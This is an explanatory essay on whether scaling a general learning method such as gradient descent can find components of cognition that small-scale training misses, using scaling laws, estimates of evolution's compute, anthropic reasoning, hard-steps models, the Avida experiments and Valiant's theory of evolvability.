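# Can a general learning method find, with enough compute, parts of cognition that small-scale training never finds?

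## The question and the ideas it rests on

A general learning method is a procedure that can produce many different abilities without being designed for any one of them. Examples include gradient descent, which is used to train today's language models, and biological evolution. Some researchers think that cognition consists of many separate components, such as planning or forming new concepts, and that current AI systems lack some of them. Researchers disagree about whether more scale (more training compute, and usually more parameters and data) would supply the missing components.

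A short 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and reasoning, contains most of the argument. It began with a writer called speck1447, who was puzzled by the unusual profile of abilities in leading language models. One possible explanation is that sheer computation works on far more problems than anyone thought, as it did on chess with IBM's Deep Blue. Another is that cognition has multiple parts that may be unrelated. In that case, sudden jumps in ability are possible, but language models probably need a change of architecture to reach superintelligence.

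Another commenter replied that evolution has no mind and still found the parts of cognition that humans have. So it is hard to rule out that scaling up some general method would find more of them, including parts that never appear with less compute. And while compute is growing fast, it is hard to tell whether a function is missing because of an obstruction, meaning a reason training will not find it at any feasible scale, or because training has not reached it yet.

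speck1447 agreed that this was the relevant consideration, but still expected language models to lack some human parts completely, and humans to lack some of theirs. The reason was an intuition about training: within a given architecture it will eventually stop favouring circuits past a certain size, however many layers one stacks. speck1447 was "not that confident" in it. Elsewhere on the forum the same writer remarked that model size is the only thing that seems to mitigate the missing part of intelligence, which is an awkward observation for a sceptic about scale.

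The debate over whether cognition has parts at all is older than this question. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* quotes a passage from evolutionary psychology that describes the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", such as one for face recognition and another for foraging. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* argues that a mind built only from such programs could not solve a new problem, because no past pattern of inputs and responses would fit it, so general mechanisms must also be central. Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS* questions whether a list of parts exists.

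The question about AI can still be asked despite all this, because it needs only the weaker claim that a system can have one ability and lack another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a similar claim and argues against ranking all minds on a single line from less to more intelligent. It also gives a reason for caution when looking for missing components, since even a very capable system of an unfamiliar kind will sometimes fail at tasks that look easy, and such a failure alone does not show that the system lacks general intelligence.

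### Networks, training and evolution

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass can do only a limited number of steps one after another. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

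Loss measures how wrong the output is. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a great deal of text. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on it; at one in a hundred the loss is 4.6. Gradient descent lowers this number by repeating one small step:

$$w \leftarrow w - s\,\nabla L(w)$$

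Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L(w)$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and $s$ for a small step size. The method works out whether raising each weight a little would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the directions that lower it. It uses only the slope at the current weights. A fully formed planner might cut the loss enormously, but if no small change towards planning lowers the loss now, nothing pushes the weights that way. Stepping stones therefore matter a great deal in what follows. A stepping stone is a simpler function that is useful in itself and from which a small change leads to a more complex one.

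Training produces circuits in a network. A circuit is a group of connected units that together compute one identifiable function, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying whatever followed it. If a network has a component of cognition, one or more circuits presumably carry it out. Training dynamics are the order in which a network learns things, how fast it learns them, and which of several possible solutions it reaches.

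Language models go through gradient descent in more than one stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. A pretrained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The model can also write a chain of thought, which is text for its own use before it answers. Each token of that text takes a new forward pass that can use the tokens before it, so the computation can run much longer than the layers alone allow. The commenter who brought up evolution also used this point to argue that a language model with a chain of thought is a general-purpose computer, so claiming that it cannot do something means claiming that no available training will find weights that do it.

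Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and an automatic check decides whether it succeeded. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common rule for code, in which the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A gradient update then makes the successful attempts more probable. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, while this rule gives one number for a whole attempt, and a problem the model never solves yields only zeros.

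Evolution produced human brains through variation and selection over an immense number of lives, without a gradient or foresight. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes make organisms differ. Some variants leave more offspring than others, the offspring inherit the traits that made the difference, and the cycle repeats.

Faith in general methods also draws on the record of AI research. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* describes an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods that scale with computation keep beating methods that rely on built-in human expertise. Computer chess is one of the examples. Chess supports the reply to speck1447 less than it might seem to, because brute-force search won without acquiring any new parts of cognition. That is what speck1447 meant by the possibility that everything is a bit like chess.

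### What a scaling law predicts

Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is an equation for the fall. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form. With simpler letters for the constants, the loss of a model with $p$ parameters, trained on $d$ tokens, is

$$L(p,d) = E + \frac{A}{p^{a}} + \frac{B}{d^{b}}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Training compute $c$ is proportional to $p$ times $d$, and with the best split between them, $L - E$ is proportional to $c^{-ab/(a+b)}$. If $a$ and $b$ were both 0.3, for example, the exponent on $c$ would be −0.15, and halving $L - E$ would take about a hundred times as much compute.

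Because of returns like these, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that compute can bring gains only for a limited time. Steady progress requires exponentially growing inputs, which cannot grow forever. He adds that their growth may be hiding fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms.

The $L$ in the equation is an average, which matters more for missing components than the exponents do. If a component lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a million, a network that acquires it lowers its average loss by only 0.000002, which is too little to see on a graph.

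Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this into a theory. They suppose that prediction draws on a large number of discrete skills, or quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. If the $k$-th skill is used with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, a network that has learned the first $n$ skills incurs extra loss whenever it needs one of the others, and the frequencies of those others add up to roughly a constant times $n^{-\alpha}$. The total loss therefore follows a smooth power law even though each skill is learned all at once. The prediction held on toy datasets. In real language models, skill frequencies roughly followed a power law that matched the observed scaling exponent, but this evidence was more tentative.

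Both sides of the LessWrong exchange can use this theory to support their view. If the theory is right, a component that appears only in large models is just a rare skill. But the theory assumes that training will get to every skill in turn, and speck1447 doubts that assumption.

The average does not settle how particular abilities change with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, results got worse with scale, went up and down, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or rose abruptly. An abrupt rise is the typical sign of an emergent ability, which tests detect in larger models but not in smaller ones of the same kind. Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. For example, results on Commonsense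 QA were irregular in one group's set-up but followed a clear scaling law in another's.

The loss also contains information that its mean leaves out. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues separated a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had hidden. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained on token-level losses to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the usual curve-fitting method. So some abilities can be predicted, but these forecasts concern tasks that already have a test, and a component that no model has yet shown may not.

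### Three conditions for finding a component

For a network to learn a component of cognition, it must be able to represent that component, the training signal must lead to it, and training must favor it over other solutions. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) discusses what has to go right before scale helps, though the practitioner who wrote it admits that a lot of it is "vibes".

Representation means that some setting of the weights computes the function. In theory this condition is easy to meet, as the essay notes, because a two-layer network can model any mathematical function if it is wide enough. In practice width is a poor substitute for depth, because a shallow network has no efficient way to build complicated features out of simpler ones. The condition is only restrictive when it includes a limit on size and on the number of steps.

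The training signal depends on the data and the objective as well as on the slope. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes training as learning ever rarer and more complex features until the model runs out of capacity, the gradients become too noisy or the fresh data run out. A model trained on ordinary web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before any serious mathematics. It may lack a mathematical skill only because the skill was so rarely useful for predicting that text, in which case a much smaller model could learn it from better-chosen data. Evidence that a model is missing a component is weak until someone has tried training on such data.

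Competition is the least obvious condition. Even if the network can represent a component and the training signal favours it, a shallower circuit or plain memorisation may lower the loss on the same examples sooner, leaving less error for the deeper solution to remove. The essay suggests, and labels as speculation, that large datasets favour general solutions. The same concept turns up hundreds of times in different words, so learning the shared structure takes fewer parameters than storing each instance. It also helps that language models are seldom trained on the same text more than a few times, whereas researchers typically made a hundred passes through MNIST, a classic image dataset. speck1447's intuition about circuit size belongs under this condition, and it would hold even for a component that a network could represent perfectly well.

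### Small scale and any feasible scale

The claim that small-scale training never finds a part of cognition is much weaker than the claim that no feasible training finds it, but evidence for the first is easy to mistake for evidence for the second. Even the weaker claim is hard to establish, because too little tuning can hide something that small-scale training would otherwise find. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues looked for a scaling law using models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and tried different numbers of training configurations (choices of settings such as the learning rate) at each size. The law was not visible with 4 configurations, was clearly visible with 64, and was accurate with 256.

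A convincing case that small models never find a component of cognition would use well-tuned models of several sizes, data with many examples that require the component, and a test that models cannot pass by memorisation. If all the models score no better than chance, the claim holds for those sizes and that training method, but the result would not show what a model a thousand times larger would do.

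How much training is feasible depends partly on hardware. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the AI Alignment Forum, estimated that the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and forecast that systems drawing 5 gigawatts would train models with 2,500 times as much raw compute, probably in 2028–2029. Better algorithms might make that equivalent to 10,000 to 25,000 times GPT-4's compute. These are one commenter's projections. Under the scaling law with the made-up exponent of −0.15, 2,500 times the compute would cut the removable loss to a little under a third of what it was. That is a large gain, but training could still miss many rare skills. Data is also a limit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory of discrete skills to a limited corpus and concludes that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills, so parameters and unique data jointly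 cap how many a model can learn.

No single experiment can show that a component lies beyond all feasible scale. The closest an experiment could come is a test on which models stay at chance across several orders of magnitude of compute while their average loss keeps falling. That result would need an explanation, such as a proof that the gradient carries almost no information about the function, because otherwise another order of magnitude might be enough. It would also help to show that the same network learns the function when given the intermediate steps, since that would place the failure in the search rather than the architecture. Refuting the claim takes only one larger model that has the component, provided it was trained with the same method and the same kind of data, because better data might also explain the gain.

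## What the example of evolution shows

Nobody has yet trained the far larger model that might settle whether scale supplies missing components. Evolution is the nearest thing to a finished experiment. It was a search of enormous size, it ran without understanding, and it ended with every component of cognition that humans have. How much follows for AI depends on which further premises one accepts:

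1. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or design.
2. It did not need extraordinary luck. On planets like the early Earth, intelligence evolves reasonably often.
3. People will be able to afford a search as powerful as the part of evolution that produced intelligence.
4. The method they scale up, which today is mostly gradient descent, finds what such a search would find.

Few people dispute premise 1, and it is enough to show that the components are physically possible and that a search without understanding reached them once. Expecting another such search to reach them also requires premise 2, because a search that succeeded by a fluke would probably fail if repeated. Concluding that a feasible search can reach them requires premise 3 as well, and a conclusion about language models requires all four.

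The commenter who answered speck1447 claimed only that success through scaling is hard to rule out. That claim holds if nobody can show that premises 2 to 4 are false, but a forecast that scaling will succeed requires them to be true.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the argument in detail. They were responding to writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible before engineers managed it. Shulman and Bostrom separate two ways of arguing from evolution to AI. The first is that engineers could run an evolutionary process again on a computer, which takes compute on something like evolution's scale. The second is that if a blind search produced intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve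 it too, by whatever method. The second argument doesn't depend on having that much compute, but it needs a separate reason for optimism about engineers, and someone who was optimistic enough about them would not need the example of evolution.

Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) turned the example into a research programme. It lists more than fifty building blocks that AI might need, including planning algorithms, causal reasoning and theory of mind (working out what others think). Clune says most researchers look for these pieces one at a time, and someone would then have to combine them all into a working machine. He instead proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the network's architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. He calls this "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced intelligence this way on Earth.

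That certainty applies only to evolution itself, not to an imitation that uses less compute. Clune concedes this, calling the computation that natural evolution required "unfathomable" and treating how to get similar results from the compute people will have as an open question. He also thinks that generating good environments is the hardest and least studied part of the task.

### How much computing evolution did

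Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to put a number on the unfathomable. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used several biological quantities as guesses at the compute needed to train it. The largest is the evolution anchor, which is all the computation in all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans:

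$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra takes a nematode, a tiny roundworm, as the typical animal. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive at any time, and the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumes 10⁴ operations per second for each worm. Large brains hardly change the total. Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would perform 7 × 10²⁴ per second, nearly as many as all the worms, but there were no humans for almost the whole period.

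Cotra gave a probability of about 10% to the evolution anchor being roughly the right amount of compute for the algorithms of 2020, and another 10% to the right amount being larger. These are personal judgments, and she writes that she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. Shulman and Bostrom had estimated that the world contains 10²⁵ neurons, counting mostly insects. They estimated that a computer would have to sustain between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to run a billion years of evolution in one year, depending mainly on how detailed the simulated neurons are. Over the year, that makes roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Cotra's figure lies inside this range, but that is only weak support for it because the range covers thirteen orders of magnitude.

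The largest published estimate for a real training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations as of September 2025. At 10²⁵ operations per second, that is 50 seconds of evolution. The anchor is larger by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴, and if training runs grow fivefold each year, the time needed to close the gap is

$$\frac{\log(2 \times 10^{14})}{\log 5} \approx 20.5\ \text{years}$$

which would be early 2046. The answer is sensitive to the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 3.6-fold yearly growth in training compute, at which the wait is 26 years. It also reports that better algorithms made each operation about three times as effective every year. Multiplying the two shortens the wait to 14 years, but there is no particular reason why tricks that make language models cheaper to train should make simulated evolution cheaper at the same pace.

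Cold Takes, a blog that explained Cotra's report to a wider audience, concluded that compute on the scale of the evolution anchor will probably become affordable this century. Energy is a serious obstacle to that. Current AI chips perform roughly 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would take at least 10²⁸ joules, equal to the sunlight that reaches the Earth in nearly two thousand years. Fivefold growth cannot last for two decades unless chips become enormously more efficient. Premise 3 therefore depends on training needing less compute than evolution used.

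Rerunning evolution might take more than 10⁴¹ operations, because that estimate covers only nervous systems. It would also require simulating the environment that those nervous systems respond to. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of this extra compute, which vary widely. One critic added about 10²⁹ operations, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹, while another estimated 10⁶⁰ for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

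How much computation the simulated world needs depends on how realistic it has to be. If the world gets as much computation as the brains in it, the total only doubles. Spread over the Earth's surface, which is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the world's share is 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each square metre. That is enough for a video game. Divided among the worms, though, it is 10⁴ operations per second each, which is too few to simulate soil, chemistry and a worm's body in any detail. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely, and they point out that AI programs often develop in very abstract worlds such as games and theorem proving.

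There are also good reasons to think the estimate is too high. Natural selection was a wasteful way of producing intelligence. Animal populations were as large as their habitats could support, which was probably far larger than the search required. Survival was a noisy measure of ability. Much of the selection acted on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune defenses against parasites that were themselves evolving. Selection also repeatedly removed the same lethal mutations. Even where cleverness helped, bigger brains used more energy and took longer to mature, so selection often worked against them.

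An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. The gap between evolution's compute and that of the largest training run is now a little over 14 orders of magnitude. Their estimates therefore range from savings that would barely help to savings that would have put evolution's results within reach years ago.

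Cotra also had some direct evidence that the anchor is too high. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations to train, which is equivalent to less than a second of evolution. If training were as inefficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Today's language models, trained with the equivalent of 50 seconds of evolution, are stronger evidence that the anchor is too high. But they need less computation partly because they learn from text written by humans, whose brains were produced by the evolutionary process whose computation the anchor measures.

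The part of Cotra's report most relevant to missing components may be its remark about learning new skills quickly, which the models of 2020 did not clearly do. Cotra thought it plausible that the models were simply too small. She also described a possible obstruction. For every set of weights that works, there could be astronomically many bad local minima, where no small change lowers the loss, and any available training method would get stuck in one. She saw no strong reason to expect this, but the evolution anchor could not rule it out, because the anchor only measures how much search evolution did.

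### One planet in ten, or one in ten billion

Premise 2 needs more support than the fact that evolution produced humans, because every observer finds that evolution produced its ancestors, however unlikely that outcome was.

Suppose that a trillion planets have life, and that intelligence initially seems equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve. If it is easy, it evolves on one planet in ten, so 100 billion planets have observers. If it is hard, it evolves on one in ten billion, so 100 planets do. An astronomer who found intelligence on a planet picked at random would have overwhelming evidence that it is easy to evolve, since the find would be a billion times more likely if it were easy than if it were hard. But nobody picked the Earth at random. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether there are 100 billion such planets or 100.

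Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. Everyone in that class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet under either hypothesis, so the observation leaves the odds at one to one.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence also counts in favour of hypotheses with more observers. If each inhabited planet has about the same number of observers, the easy hypothesis has a billion times as many as the hard one, so the odds that intelligence is easy become a billion to one. The astronomer got the same ratio by picking a planet at random.

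SIA therefore supports premise 2 with almost no further evidence, which makes Shulman and Bostrom uneasy. They consider a more extreme case in which "hard" means that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times more probable than the easy one, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. Followers of SIA must also be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they gave the idea any probability to begin with.

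The self-indication assumption (SIA) also does not simply favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Humans arrived 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of other intelligent life. If intelligence evolved very quickly and often, fewer observers would find themselves in an old galaxy that appears empty.

The choice of rule changes how much compute a rerun of evolution would need. If intelligence evolves on one planet in ten billion and each failure takes as much compute as a success, a rerun would take about ten billion attempts, or 10⁵¹ operations. At fivefold growth per year, compute would need another 14 years to cover the difference, even if that growth could continue. The critics whose estimates Ahuja and Schmidt collected proposed smaller corrections for selection effects. The largest was six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor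 to 10⁴⁷ operations.

People who reason by SSA can still learn about premise 2 from anything that observers did not need in order to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose that, before looking at Earth, we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Humans would be here either way, so finding bats on Earth makes the common case a hundred times as likely as the rare one.

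### Clever animals

Intelligence outside the human line is similar evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memory and tool use. Crows and ravens, which last shared an ancestor with humans about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves and deceive one another to protect their food stores. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, separated from the human line for about 100 million years, also use tools.

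Observers would not necessarily have found any of this, so it suggests that complex learning, memory and tool use can evolve without extraordinary luck once nervous systems exist. Some components of cognition are therefore probably not hard for an unguided search to find, at least if the search starts with animals.

It is less clear how far the evidence reaches beyond those components. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three readings. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve. Or the animals' level of intelligence may be easy to evolve, but the step from there to human intelligence hard. Or a common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was easy to extend. Eyes show how a common ancestor could make later evolution easier. They evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all of them use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes,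 which the common ancestor already had.

Behaviour can also mislead, because a crow's brain may solve problems in a way that selection could never have extended to human-level thought, much as chess programs beat grandmasters with methods that are little use for anything else. The lack of another species with human-level intelligence is weaker evidence than it seems that the last stage of its evolution was hard. The first species to reach that level takes over the niche and drives rivals to extinction, so most observers would find themselves alone even if that stage were easy.

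### Hard steps

The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth gives some further evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that we have no reason in advance to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to match the period for which a planet stays habitable. If the typical time were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early in the Earth's history. But it took more than four billion years, and perhaps one billion remain before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. So unless the two times happen to be similar, intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and most planets like the Earth never get it.

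In Carter's model, intelligence depends on a sequence of hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson explains the mathematics with an example in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the few attempts that succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, and so would a lock that normally took a million years. The time a hard step took in a successful run therefore doesn't show how hard it was.

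They do limit how many there were. If a planet needs $n$ hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed at some point before their habitable period $T$ runs out, the share that succeed by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

With many hard steps, nearly all the successes come just before the end of the available time. If $t$ is 4.5 billion years and $T$ is 5.6 billion, then with one hard step, about 80% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. With seven steps, about a fifth would have, and with twenty, only about 1%. The Earth's spare billion years are therefore evidence against a long chain of lucky breaks, and against the idea that hundreds or thousands of them sped up the whole course of evolution.

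The model also implies that probably no more than one hard step happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. If there were seven steps and the last was recent, the other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the last six million would be under 1%. The differences between human cognition and that of other apes therefore probably did not require several hard steps. They could still have required one, and the model puts no limit on how improbable that step could be.

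In a 2025 reassessment of the hard-steps model, Mills and colleagues proposed that there may have been no hard steps. They argue that humans could not have appeared much earlier than they did, because changes in the Earth's environment, such as rising oxygen, made the planet suitable for successive kinds of life only in stages. Innovations that seem to have happened only once need not have been improbable either. Other lineages may have made them and then died out, or the first to succeed may have kept competitors from getting started. If this is right, the late arrival of humans no longer suggests that intelligence is rare, and premise 2 is more plausible. But the proposal is a different explanation of the same dates from one planet, so it weakens an argument that evolution was lucky without showing that it wasn't.

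Someone who accepts SIA has little reason to doubt premise 2, and someone who prefers SSA has moderate reason to believe it for the period after nervous systems appeared. The evidence is weakest for whatever is unique to humans and for the origin of neurons, which evolved only once. Shulman and Bostrom find it somewhat less implausible that early neurons hide a serious design problem for AI than that lucky geology or an absence of meteor impacts does. The possible difficulty with neurons is less worrying for AI because researchers have already built artificial units that learn, unless real neurons do something important that the artificial ones leave out.

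### Running evolution again

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that people still lack some of the ideas needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he broadly agrees that someone with enough compute could find it by running a "big evolution". In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gives two reasons why this does not make AGI very likely very soon.

He expects an artificial evolution to stall, either because life never starts or because the creatures never develop far beyond what the programmers built in. A more detailed world or a search over many possible worlds might help, but both need more compute. The savings in compute that Shulman and Bostrom hope for may make the problem worse, because a shortcut can remove a direction in which the process needed to search, and nobody would know until it stalled.

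The best reply is that a training run can start with a system that already learns, rather than with the first replicators. Cotra's anchor is an amount of compute, and she allows for using it on any kind of training run, including one very large network trained on far more data than current trends suggest. Benson-Tilsen's essay partly answers this reply in a passage about self-play, where a system trains against copies of itself. Self-play supplies endless data of rising difficulty, as evolution arguably did, but he argues that the version in evolution, or in children's play, is much richer than a program playing a board game against itself. A useful example of an idea may therefore lack the idea's full power. Clune had this difficulty in mind when he called environments the hardest part.

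Benson-Tilsen's other objection is that evolution took a great deal of serial time. Each generation inherits from the one before, so extra computers can simulate more creatures at once but can't run successive generations in parallel. To fit 600 million years into one year, simulated life would have to run 600 million times faster than real life. If a worm's nervous system needs even ten updates per second, the simulation would need six billion sequential updates per second. That is more than the number of clock cycles a typical chip completes in a second, so no amount of today's kind of hardware would be enough. Cotra found a milder form of the same problem, since some of the training she considered would need thousands of forward passes per second to finish in a reasonable time.

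An engineer could shorten the creatures' lives, skip the stretches in which nothing relevant to cognition happened, or get more improvement out of each step. Benson-Tilsen accepts that such shortcuts probably exist but counts finding them as significant conceptual progress, which more compute does not automatically bring. People have already found shortcuts to some components of cognition. Networks trained by gradient descent learn to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation and far fewer sequential steps than evolution needed. Whether gradient descent is also a shortcut to components that no network has yet shown depends on how closely it resembles evolution's search.

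## How evolution's search differs from gradient descent

Evolution, like gradient descent, can stall where no small change helps. Biologists can seldom observe how evolution gets past such a point, because the intermediate forms are extinct. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) observed the process on a computer.

### Building a hard function out of easy ones

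The Avida software held a population of 3,600 small programs that copied themselves. Each program's genome was a loop of instructions from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Copying errors sometimes changed, added or deleted an instruction. Each new program replaced a neighbour, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

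A program earned energy, which let it run faster, by reading in strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputting the correct result of a logic function. Nine functions earned a reward. The instruction set contained only one logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so programs had to build every other function from NANDs. The easiest functions doubled a program's energy. The hardest, EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree, needs at least five NANDs and multiplied the energy by 32. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the easiest function.

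EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, after 51 to 721 mutational steps. In every case several simpler functions had evolved first, but no particular one was necessary. Lenski and colleagues examined one population in detail. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. A single mutation had completed the function, but most of the code it needed was already there, and 22 of the 35 instructions were also needed for simpler functions.

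In another 50 populations, only EQU earned extra energy. None of them evolved it, even though they produced an average of 21.5 million genomes each, compared with 12.2 million in the first group. When only one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

EQU might still be reachable without rewards for simpler functions. Its failure to evolve in all fifty runs is compatible with a chance of up to about 6% per run, and a longer run would have a better chance. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length, and without the simpler rewards the search relies almost entirely on luck.

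Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that rewarding useful intermediates had unfairly favored the evolution of EQU. They answer that evolutionary theory requires such intermediates. That is a fair answer for biology, but an AI system's training may not provide them. Pretraining looks more like the environment with nine rewards, because many partial skills help to predict text. Training that rewards only fully correct answers looks more like the environment that rewarded only EQU.

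Some of the steps that led to EQU were harmful. In the population the researchers followed closely, 45 of the 111 steps raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU knocked out the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that genome, but the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the mutation had been necessary in that genome. They found the same pattern in three of the 23 successful populations.

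Gradient descent with small steps would not take such a route, because it only moves downhill on the loss. In real training, each update uses a random sample of the data, so some updates make the overall loss worse, but a typical update does far less harm than a mutation that halves fitness. It is hard to tell from Avida how much this difference matters. Twenty of the 23 populations did not depend on a harmful mutation in the step just before EQU, though some may have depended on earlier ones.

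### How strong a learner evolution is

Avida is one search in one artificial world. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asks what any search of this kind can find with realistic numbers of organisms and generations. He treats evolution as a form of learning from examples.

In his model an organism meets conditions that consist of $n$ variables, each +1 or −1. One variable might be whether a certain protein is present. An ideal function $f$ gives the best response to each combination of conditions, again +1 or −1. The organism's genome encodes some other function, $r$, and its performance is

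$$\text{Perf}(r) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x)\,r(x)\,]$$

where the average runs over conditions $x$ as often as they occur in the environment. The organism gains a point whenever its response is the best one and loses a point whenever it is not. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that responds at random scores about 0.

In each generation, the genome produces a limited number of mutants. Each mutant has a limited number of experiences, which give a rough estimate of its performance. If any mutants beat the parent by more than a set margin, one of them becomes the next parent. Otherwise, the next parent is one of the genomes that performed about as well as the current parent, possibly the parent itself.

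Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting genome, with numbers of mutants, experiences and generations that grow only polynomially with the number of variables, $n$. They may grow like $n^2$, for example, but not like $2^n$. With 100 variables, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about 10³⁰.

Suppose the best response is +1 only when three conditions all hold, and every combination of conditions is equally common. An organism that always responds +1 is wrong 7/8 of the time. A mutation that makes it check one of the three conditions cuts its error rate to 3/8. Checking a second cuts it to 1/8, and checking the third eliminates errors. Even a mutation that makes it check an irrelevant condition helps at first, because the organism then responds +1 less often and is wrong only half the time. A later mutation can swap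 the irrelevant condition for a relevant one. Valiant proved that functions of this kind are evolvable when all combinations are equally common, and that parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of certain variables are +1, are not.

According to the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are the same as those a learner can learn from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner asks how closely some function $g$ correlates with the unknown $f$. It gets an approximate answer and never sees an individual example.

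Half of the proof is easy because performance is a correlation with $f$, so a learner can imitate evolution by querying the performance of each mutant. For the other half, Feldman built an evolutionary algorithm that tests correlations through selection. Roughly, a mutation adds $g$ to the organism's behaviour, and whether the mutant does better shows whether $g$ correlates with $f$.

Many learners get more information than evolution does. In the general statistical query model, a learner can ask for the average of any quantity that depends on an example and its correct label. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, the learner sees the examples themselves, which is enough to learn parity.

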